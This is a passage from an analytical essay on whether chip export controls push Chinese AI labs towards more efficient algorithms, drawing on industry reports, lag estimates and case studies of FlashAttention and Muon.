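A lab will pay no more to save a chip than the price of the cheapest alternative. Section two described a lab that values one more chip at $80,000, though the list price is $30,000. Suppose it can now rent an equivalent chip for $48,000 over the chip's life. A method that does the work of one chip is then worth $48,000 to the lab. The controls still make efficiency research more valuable, but by $18,000 per chip saved instead of $50,000.

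The 60% premium in this example matches a tentative estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much more Chinese companies pay for compute than they would without sanctions. The ceiling holds only if the lab can get as many chips as it wants at that price. Rental contracts are limited, and Nvidia does not service large clusters of smuggled chips, so the value of a saved chip is probably somewhat higher.

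Moving training to Huawei's chips also takes engineers away from work on better algorithms, because they have to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips. Labs that expect plentiful Chinese chips by 2028 have less reason to begin research that will produce results only after that.

Some effort moved towards efficiency despite these alternatives. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* reports that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted in relative terms towards adapting models cheaply, compressing them and running them on small devices. This fits the direction claim, but ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the controls and gave researchers everywhere a new reason to study these topics. Most of these methods also make existing models cheaper to adapt or run but do little to reduce the cost of training new ones.

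### The rule on overseas data centres

Renting computing power was largely legal until November 2026. BIS, the US export-control agency, had advised that merely providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A new rule, in effect since 19 November, requires a licence when a data centre abroad gives a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

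That limit is low for training a flagship model, though not for every use. With 750 H100s, a lab could repeat DeepSeek-V3's official training in about five months. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to linked ones that share resources or workloads. A lab may therefore be able to spread small experiments across several unconnected data centres, but not a single large training run. If so, the rule restricts training compute more than experimental compute.

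The rule is a partial natural experiment because it hit some labs harder than others and its timing had little to do with Chinese algorithms. BIS issued it after a scandal over the diversion of Nvidia chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If scarcity speeds up discovery, Moonshot should produce more new efficient methods over the next few years than similar labs that lost less compute. Alibaba is a poorer test because it has its own chips and, reportedly, a large stockpile of Nvidia's.

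The first reports are of delays. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites two unnamed people who said the model was behind schedule. One said the rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

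The rule took effect on 19 November and gave existing providers until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, so it can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 missed November. The same person blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, which had become more effective.

Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that such safeguards mainly affect post-training, and therefore updates to existing models, while a loss of rented compute affects the large initial training runs behind new flagships. On that reasoning, Z.ai's problem looks more like a shortage of compute, because it released an update, GLM-5.4, in November, while its new flagship is late. But a 3-trillion-parameter model could be late for many other reasons, including technical trouble.

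Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas compute, and that capacity in China could not replace it. The person guessed that Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters. If the account is accurate, the company does not expect better algorithms to make up for the lost compute within that time.

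Moonshot has reportedly responded mostly by looking for substitutes. According to The Business Times, it has tried to rent more compute in Europe, plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and has begun to distil models from Google and Meta now that Anthropic's and OpenAI's are harder to use. These details also come from unnamed sources.

Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that training of the Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said the company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Alibaba expects to train Qwen increasingly on its own chips.

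GLM-5.4 is the best sign so far of an algorithmic response. It is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai claims that a new design lets it match models with 2–3 trillion. That would be a large gain, but the claim is the company's own, and work on the design must have begun before the rule took effect.

A few weeks is too short a time to see whether the rule has led to new methods. AI researchers work faster than inventors did in the 1860s, but patents for cotton gins peaked more than two years after the Union blockade began, and the effects in Liu and colleagues' study of Chinese importers grew for years. China may also keep most of its rented compute, because BIS will decide on licences case by case and the rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank short videos. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional tenth of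 China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of the country's most useful compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

The Chinese government has also caused some of the scarcity. The US has approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but China has in effect blocked imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. It could relax this policy if the shortage became too harmful, and many H200s are reportedly already in Hong Kong.

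### What the labs say about scarcity

Leaders of Chinese labs seldom say the shortage has helped them. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek called the chip bans a problem in 2024, and Lau and Wu spoke of delays and deficits. In July 2025, Z.ai said it had enough compute and did not plan to buy more chips, according to Forbes Ukraine's *Китайські стартапи здешевлюють ШІ*. In June 2026, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027. Z.ai's head, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long".

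All of them have reasons to slant what they say. A start-up raising money wants to appear well supplied, while a large company may stress the shortage to explain slow progress to investors. But executives who believed scarcity had made their researchers more productive would have good reason to tell investors, and Lau and Wu reportedly talked about delays and hardware instead.

The shortage can also reduce the money and staff available for research. The smaller labs are unprofitable and depend on new releases to raise funds, so a long delay could leave them unable to pay for any research. One Shanghai investor told Hindustan Times that talented engineers might move to where computing power is available.

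### Does a small lag prove greater efficiency?

Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. Epoch AI found that they had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a similar, later Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It also cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind. The article suggests that the distillation crackdown could widen the gap to nine months, but doesn't explain how it reached that figure.

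80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares a Chinese lag of about six and a half months with an American compute advantage of roughly 16 times. This comparison alone does not show that Chinese labs have much better algorithms.

The Institute for Progress estimated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would normally mean a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers about half of this, according to *United States vs China*, a market commentary (Heffernan, 2026). If progress compounds at a steady rate, halving the lead is equivalent to cutting the compute gap from 16-fold to fourfold, the square root of 16. Chinese models therefore perform as if their makers had four times as much compute as they do, a difference that efficiency, distillation or other causes must explain.

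This result depends heavily on the size of the compute gap. The AI Futures Project has used a fivefold American advantage instead. At the same rate of progress, a fivefold gap would produce a lag of about seven and a half months, which is close to the actual lag, so there would be almost no extra efficiency to explain.

A country's total compute is also a poor guide to how much compute one lab can put into one model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment: a company with fewer production lines can still make a flagship product, but it can't make as many. Chinese labs' best models can therefore come close to American ones even though the labs have much less compute for experiments and for users. Denain and Wu's figures are consistent with this, since final training runs took a larger share of research spending at Z.ai and MiniMax than at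 OpenAI.

Chinese labs also keep the lag small by learning from the leaders' results, which any follower can do whether or not it is short of chips. Anthropic attributes the small lag to loopholes in the export controls and to distillation. Anthropic is an interested party, but independent researchers have found large amounts of rented and smuggled compute, which is consistent with its explanation.

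The size of the lag also varies with the task. A joint US–UK assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models in cyber capabilities, although it ranked highly on public leaderboards. A six-month lag on general tests may therefore understate the extra compute a Chinese lab would need to match an American model on every task.

A lag that has stayed near seven months means that Chinese models have improved at about the same pace as American ones. That alone doesn't show that Chinese labs make faster algorithmic progress. If their compute grew more slowly, better algorithms may have made up part of the difference, but so may distillation, which is training on the outputs of rivals' models. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare models of equal ability, trained without distillation, and know how much compute each lab had used. Leading American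 labs do not publish how much compute they used for their newest models.

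## Do labs with plenty of compute neglect efficiency research?

A chip shortage can cause a lab to do new efficiency research only if the lab would have skipped that research when it had plenty of chips. American AI companies have far more compute than their Chinese rivals, so their record is the best evidence of whether labs with plenty of compute neglect efficiency.

### What a saving is worth

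The market-size effect suggests that the labs with the most compute should do the most efficiency research, because the same percentage saving is worth more to them. A method that saves 10% of compute is worth $100 million a year to a lab that spends $1 billion a year on compute, but only $1 million to a lab that spends $10 million. If the method costs $5 million to develop, including engineers' time and test runs, the larger lab recovers that in less than three weeks and the smaller one in five years. To recover the $5 million within a year, the larger lab would need a saving of only 0.5%, while the smaller lab would need 50%.

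Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Saving 1% of that would be worth $89 million.

Export controls make each remaining chip more valuable to a lab, but they also reduce the number of chips that an efficiency gain can free. If controls cut the $1 billion lab's supply to a third, a 10% saving frees chips with a market price of about $33 million, down from $100 million. The saving is worth more to the lab than before only if the lab now values each chip at more than three times its market price.

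### Why a rich lab might skip it anyway

Buying chips can be faster than inventing a way to use fewer, and a lab knows what it will get. Researchers' time is also scarce. Suppose five engineers could either save $100 million of compute or improve a model enough to add $200 million to profits. If the lab can't hire more engineers as good as these, it will have them improve the model, even though the efficiency project would have saved 20 times what it cost. A compute shortage might lead the lab to choose the efficiency project instead, but it would then lose the improvement to its model.

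A lab may also accept inefficiency in a large training run because a failed run is expensive. Meta made Llama 3.1 405B a dense model to keep training stable, although a sparse model would have needed far fewer operations per token.

Google has both pursued small savings and overlooked some. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose programs and automated tests select the best. One of its programs schedules work in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Another made an important calculation in the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. Google put both programs to use, as the market-size effect predicts.

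But Google's engineers had missed these savings. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, by up to 32.5%. It changed low-level instructions that engineers usually leave alone because compilers have already optimised them heavily. Google DeepMind reports that the system replaces weeks of expert work on such code with days of automated experiments. The main obstacle seems to have been experts' time, and Google got around it by using computers to search for improvements.

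Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Klarna has a much smaller computing budget than Google, yet it had missed a twofold gain while Google was making gains of 1%. This is a single example reported by the company that sells the tool, but it fits the market-size argument.

### Falling prices and rising bills

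American labs have repeatedly released models that match older ones at a lower price. Amodei points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell across the industry from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price from archived price lists. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, this cost fell about five- to tenfold a year.

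Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and from companies accepting lower profits. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After they also adjusted for hardware, the remaining fall was about threefold a year. For the science benchmark, the 90% range was 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

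The threefold figure reflects work at both Chinese and American labs, because many open-weight models are Chinese. Prices fell faster when the study included closed models, especially in mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins, but secret efficiency gains at closed labs would have the same effect on prices.

When the study included all open-weight models instead of only the best for their price, the hardware-adjusted cost of reaching a given science score did not clearly fall. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the developers of the added models had goals other than low prices, such as faster answers.

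Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as models became larger and produced longer chains of reasoning. Labs were making existing capabilities cheaper while using more compute to reach new ones.

Sparse models help explain the lower prices. Among open-weight models, mixture-of-experts designs offered the best value at most moderate and high performance levels, though they also tended to be newer and may have had other advantages. Google researchers published a sparse mixture-of-experts design in 2017, long before the export controls.

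The evidence from low-precision training is less clear. Nvidia's software supported 8-bit training before DeepSeek-V3, yet DeepSeek's engineers knew of no earlier large open model that had used it. Labs with more chips may have neglected the method, or closed labs may already have been using it.

Training efficiency also seems to have improved quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much the score rises with compute when the training method stays the same. On average, each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 points. Frontier models gained a further 0.297 points a year that compute did not explain. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

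That estimate is very uncertain. The saving could be from nothing to 50-fold, depending on which Llama family they used. If the central estimate is roughly right, the labs with the most capable models were not neglecting efficiency on any large scale.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in training methods. Pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, had typically used about 100 times as much compute as the post-training that follows. In 2024, researchers found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason, which let a model perform as well with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

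In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI would have needed more time, data and experimental compute to apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

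OpenAI still increased its spending on research compute, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. One of the world's richest labs chose a smaller training run partly because it was short of compute for experiments. This supports the idea that scarcity influences research decisions, but it also shows that labs can face such scarcity without export controls. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

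### How secrecy distorts the comparison

Labs get credit only for the methods they publish. DeepSeek has described its methods in detail, while the leading American labs disclose much less. Counting published methods therefore overstates how inventive labs with few chips are compared with labs that have many.

Amodei says that every frontier company regularly discovers compute multipliers, many of about 1.2x, some of about 2x and occasionally one of about 10x. He also suggests that American labs may already have had DeepSeek's innovations. He is well placed to know what Anthropic has found, but he has a stake in the answer and names none of the methods, so outsiders can't check his claims.

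*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared how well 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 performed for the compute used to train them, adjusting for release date. It estimated that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. The estimates for the American companies in the study were all higher, from about 5 times for Meta to about 60 times for Microsoft and Nvidia.

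If plentiful compute led labs to neglect efficiency, one would expect the opposite result, but the comparison has serious weaknesses. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of training compute for large closed models. Overestimates would make the closed labs look less efficient than they are, and underestimates would make them look more efficient. The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are also too imprecise to show that these labs were more efficient than small developers.

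Developers also score higher on this measure if they use good data or train on the outputs of larger "teacher" models, whose compute isn't counted. The ranking depends on which models the study includes. When only the larger models from major developers are compared, its estimates imply that DeepSeek was about seven times as efficient as Meta.

The study found that developers of smaller models tended to be slightly more efficient, but the tendency was not statistically significant. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of that variation may reflect waste, but some models were designed for tasks that the benchmark doesn't measure.

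In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. He argues that better data on frontier models would do much to settle how fast AI could improve without more compute. The same data would also help show whether labs with few chips make faster progress.

### RAND's argument and a reply

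In a February 2025 RAND commentary, Lin and Heim cited Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's small version of GPT-4 as evidence that efficiency gains are normal even at rich labs. The trend also predates the export controls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Lin and Heim argued that scarce compute also limits the search for better methods. They compared AI development to chemistry, where researchers try many mixtures before they find one that works. A company with more chips can try more methods. They suggested that DeepSeek's efficiency gains may have come from its access to a large cluster before the export controls. OpenAI's use of compute fits their emphasis on experiments, which took up most of its compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

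Labs with plenty of compute can do a lot of efficiency research and still leave some possible projects undone. A lab stops when the next project would take engineers away from more valuable work. If chips become more valuable, some of the projects it rejected become worth doing. AlphaEvolve's discoveries show that some savings were still available even at Google.

Some of those projects also need little compute for experiments. Engineers can test a faster version of one calculation on a few chips, whereas DeepSeek had to train models on about a trillion tokens to check its 8-bit method. A chip shortage should therefore slow software work less than research into new training methods.

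This reply makes it more plausible that scarce compute steers research toward efficiency, but it gives less support to the claim that a restricted lab makes more progress overall. A 23% improvement to one part of Gemini's software cut the model's training time by only 1%. A lab would need many such improvements to make up for one large gain that it lacked the chips to discover.

### When cheaper AI leads to more spending on compute

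A rich lab might neglect efficiency research if it saw better algorithms only as a way to buy fewer chips, because it doesn't need to cut back. Epoch AI, in an analysis written after DeepSeek released R1, argues that better algorithms usually give labs a reason to buy more chips. Whether labs buy more or fewer depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people can buy. This elasticity differs from the two in section two, which concern how labs combine their inputs.

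Suppose better algorithms halve the price of AI services. If the elasticity is 2, customers use four times as much AI relative to other goods, so their relative spending on it doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much, and relative spending falls to 71% of its previous level.

Epoch AI suggests that spending might rise because cheaper AI can replace more human labour, and because better algorithms can make a large training run more worthwhile by producing a better model. It expects DeepSeek-V3's main innovations, including latent attention, to help even the largest models. If so, a lab with a huge cluster had a strong reason to look for them.

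Spending on compute could still fall if people stopped finding new uses for AI. The cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. US spending on computers rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000, but that share then declined, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer already had one. If the same happens with AI, a method that halves the compute needed may mainly reduce labs' bills. Labs would still want the saving but would have less reason to spend it on larger models.

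Epoch AI also points out that investment in AI chips grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved. That disproves the idea that better algorithms must reduce spending, but it doesn't show that the improvements caused the increase. Investors may have spent more because they expected AI to become valuable for other reasons.

### How much compute is plenty?

American labs have more chips than Chinese labs, but they are also short of chips. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing power and chips through 2045, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said in September 2026 that finding enough computing power was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress".

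Lack of money is not the main cause of the shortage. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said supply still trails demand in the short term. An extra chip can therefore be worth more than its market price to an American lab too.

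Labs can also easily reuse the chips that efficiency gains free up. Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* reports that Anthropic manages its capacity as "a single, fungible pool". If a better method reduces the compute needed to answer users, the company can use the freed capacity for experiments.

Comparing Chinese and American labs therefore means comparing a severe shortage with a milder one. If scarcity does encourage efficiency research, it will do so to some extent in both groups, and the difference between them will understate the effect. The two shortages may also differ in how long they last. Anthropic aims to double its computing power in 2027, so it has less reason to start a slow research project to save chips than a lab that expects its supply to stay limited.

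## What has been invented with little compute?

University groups and independent researchers have long had far fewer chips than the large AI companies, Chinese or American, yet they invented several important methods used in today's large models. This suggests that discovering better algorithms doesn't always require a lot of compute, although larger organisations often paid to test whether the methods worked at scale.

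### The compute behind 36 methods

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) identified 36 methods used to pre-train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The developers had already adopted some of these methods in earlier versions. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, chose these models because they were among the best open ones when they came out and their developers had described the training in detail.

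For each method, Barnett added up the operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, which he calls hardware capacity. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips.

He then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under a compute cap. The answer was about half, whether the cap was the number of operations OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, or the use of eight H100s.

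In Barnett's list, 18 of the 36 methods used less than 10²¹ operations, which is under a three-thousandth of the compute used in V3's main training run. Doubling that limit would add only three more methods. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed could perform 10²¹ operations in less than four days. The table applies the same speed to some of Barnett's figures.

| Method | Year | Operations in the published experiments | Time on eight H100s |
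|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 47 minutes |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 days |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 7 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, a guide to balancing model size and data | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | about a year |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.56 × 10²³ | about 19 months |
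| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | nearly 4 years |

Some methods that take few operations to develop still require many chips. Nine of the 36 methods used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. But some of these methods coordinate large clusters. Researchers tested PTD-P, a 2021 method for dividing a model among many chips, on hardware as fast as about 480 H100s. A group with only eight chips could have developed grouped-query attention given enough time, but it could not have tested PTD-P at that size.

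The result for eight H100s is also less certain than the one for operations. Barnett lists hardware capacity for only 23 methods, 13 of which used less than eight H100s' worth. Another 13 methods have no figure, and they include ten of the 12 that used more than 10²² operations. If those papers had reported their hardware, the share of methods possible with eight H100s might well have been below half.

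Barnett's count also gives every method equal weight. SentencePiece, a tool for splitting text into tokens, counts as much as the transformer. DeepSeek's latent attention and its version of mixture of experts, which did much to make V3 efficient, both took more than 10²³ operations to develop. Half of the methods could therefore account for much more or much less than half of the progress. Barnett suggests that later work should estimate the compute-equivalent gain of each method and compare it with the compute used to develop it.

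### Compute used and compute required

Barnett's figures are a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, because papers usually leave out failed experiments and early exploration. His totals also exclude the earlier research behind each method and any later tests on larger models.

Researchers may have needed less compute than the figures show. A team with plenty of chips has little reason to use the smallest model that would answer its question, or to stop an unpromising run early. Suppose a paper reports experiments that took 10²¹ operations, and the team used another 4 × 10²¹ on attempts it did not publish, for a total of 5 × 10²¹. If a more careful team could have made the same discovery with a tenth of that total, the discovery required only half the published figure.

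Researchers' use of compute has grown quickly. Among the methods that needed more than a negligible number of operations, that number grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity across the whole list grew 2.14-fold a year (interval 1.44 to 2.76). Computing speed per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

If these trends continue, the median method in 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and the median among methods that use more than a negligible number of operations will be 10²⁴ operations. Without a US licence, a Chinese company can now use only about 750 H100s in an overseas data centre. The hardware projection is very sensitive to the growth rate. Over three years, hardware grows almost tenfold at a rate of 2.14-fold a year, but threefold at 1.44-fold a year. Researchers may also have used more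 chips because they had more, rather than because they were running out of discoveries that needed little compute.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware already. This is evidence against the view that scarcity would nearly stop a lab's discoveries, but it doesn't support the lab-rate claim, which requires a restricted lab to discover more than it otherwise would have. Barnett's data come from a period when the leading labs had plenty of compute. He thinks strong caps could push researchers towards methods that need less compute to develop and are more useful for small systems, but the size of that effect can't be estimated from his data.

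### FlashAttention

For a text of 1,000 tokens, attention produces a table of up to a million scores for each head. A standard program writes this table to the chip's main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, and then writes and reads the weights. On Nvidia's A100, main memory transfers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. The memory next to the processing units transfers about 19 terabytes per second but holds only about 20 megabytes, so the processing units spend much of their time waiting for data from main memory.

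*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids writing the table to main memory. Its program loads a small block of data into the fast memory, calculates the scores for that block, adds their contribution to the result, and moves on to the next block.

Softmax, the step that turns scores into weights, is hard to compute one block at a time. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the whole row, but that total isn't available until the last block. FlashAttention keeps a running total and corrects it along the way. To keep the numbers small, it first subtracts the highest score so far from every score.

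Suppose the first block contains the scores 2 and 1. The highest score is 2, so the running total is e⁰ + e⁻¹, or 1.368. The second block contains 4 and 3, and its total is also 1.368. Since the highest score is now 4, the program multiplies the old total by e⁻², which gives 0.185, and adds the second block's total. The result is 1.553, the same as if it had processed all four scores together.

Training needs the table again to work out how to adjust the model's parameters, and FlashAttention recalculates it instead of storing it. In a test with a GPT-2 model, this increased the arithmetic by 13% but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the calculation's running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. If we measured algorithmic progress only by the number of operations, FlashAttention would count as slightly worse than the method it replaced.

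Dao and colleagues ran their main training tests on eight A100s. They trained the smallest GPT-2 in 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days using a popular program from Hugging Face and 4.7 days using Nvidia's Megatron. All three models were equally accurate.

Large companies could adopt FlashAttention without an expensive test. It computes the same attention as before, so a company only had to check that the outputs matched and the program ran faster. Meta used it for Llama. FlashAttention is still useful on today's chips, where it typically runs two to three times as fast as a standard program, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods.

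Adapting the program to each new generation of chips is more expensive because it takes a lot of specialised engineering. Companies now do some of this work. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) describe a version for Nvidia's B200 that ran 7.3% faster on average than FlashAttention-4 in their main comparison. Two of them work at Meta and the third at Colfax Research.

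Dao and his co-authors had fewer chips than Google or Meta, but they had other kinds of help. Several US government agencies funded them, technology companies supported them, and they had research credits for cloud computing. They started from code that Nvidia had published, and its author explained it to them. They also discussed attention with Markus Rabe and Charles Staats of Google, who had published a memory-saving version about six months earlier. So researchers at one of the companies with the most compute were working on much the same problem.

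### Muon

Muon, which DeepSeek used to train V4, is an optimizer, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters. AdamW, which has been the standard optimizer for large language models, sets the size of each parameter's change separately. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) instead adjusts a whole matrix of parameters at once.

The change that training proposes for a matrix is a combination of changes in many independent directions, and a few of these usually dominate. Muon makes all of them roughly equally strong, so that the model also learns from the weaker ones. Separating the directions exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix down and applies a formula five times, using only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly. Each time, the strength x of a direction becomes

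3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A direction that starts with a strength of 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. One that starts at 0.01 ends at 0.70. The strengths don't all reach exactly 1, but small language models train just as well with final strengths between about 0.7 and 1.3.

Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100s. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the training took 45 minutes in early 2024 and three minutes by January 2025. Muon alone improved the record by a factor of 1.35.

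Jordan and his co-authors also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to the level of the largest GPT-2 in 80 chip-hours, which cost $175. At that price, a three-minute run on eight chips costs less than a dollar.

The contest also gave other researchers a reason to trust the result. Many earlier optimizers had beaten AdamW in their inventors' papers but not in practice, often because the inventors had tuned AdamW poorly. In the speedrun, anyone who could do better with a well-tuned AdamW could have taken the record back. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, all using Muon.

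The speedrun could not show whether Muon would work for models a hundred times larger. Yuchen Jin, one of Muon's inventors, provided most of the project's chip time and ran the tests on larger models, but only up to 1.5 billion parameters.

Moonshot funded the work of adapting Muon to larger models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more data, partly because some parameters grew too large. They added weight decay, a standard technique that pulls parameters slightly towards zero at every step, and rescaled the updates so that matrices of different shapes would learn at similar rates. In models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the corrected Muon matched AdamW using about 52% of the operations, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9.

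Moonshot then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. For comparison, it trained a second copy with AdamW on 1.2 trillion tokens. When both had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version did better on most tests. It scored 37.2 on one programming benchmark, compared with 29.3 for the AdamW version, but did slightly worse on a set of difficult reasoning problems.

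By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so Moonlight took about 8 × 10²² operations and the AdamW copy another 1.6 × 10²². On eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed, Moonlight would have taken about nine months and the copy about two. The speedrun's participants could find a promising optimizer for a few dollars per attempt, but few of them could have paid for this test.

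Muon was also harder to use on a large cluster, because it needs a whole matrix to calculate a change and each chip normally holds only part of one. Its inventors had estimated that it would add only 0.5% to the operations needed to train a model like Llama 3.1 405B. *Dion* (2025) objected that this estimate assumes no two chips repeat the same work, but Moonshot's program could not avoid such repetition.

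Nvidia has since measured Muon's overhead while training Kimi K2, one of Moonshot's later models, on 256 of its GB300 chips. The chips did 2% less work per second on the model itself with Muon than with AdamW. This slowdown is small compared with the savings if Muon cuts the operations needed by close to half.

Other researchers have confirmed that Muon works in fairly large models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested it on models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, using up to about 5 × 10²² operations per run, and found that it consistently matched or beat AdamW. *Muon optimizer for dummies*, an introductory blog post, reports that developers have used a modified version for models with about a trillion parameters. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) says Muon is increasingly common in language model training, although researchers are still working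 out why it behaves as it does.

### What small groups can't test

Most researchers outside large companies have very few chips. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) asked language researchers how many GPUs, the chips most AI models run on, they could use. Of the 229 who answered, 62% had fewer than eight. The 15 people with the most averaged about 640 each, while the 201 with the fewest averaged between five and six. A cap of eight H100s would not have affected most of these researchers.

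Researchers at large companies had more GPUs than those at small companies or universities. But they were only slightly less likely to think that more compute would make their research more valuable.

The survey took place before companies made their largest purchases of AI chips, so the gap has probably widened since. Academic researchers are also limited by how long they can use chips, because universities share them among many people. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), another survey of academic computing, therefore asked researchers how many chips they could get and how long they could use a given number.

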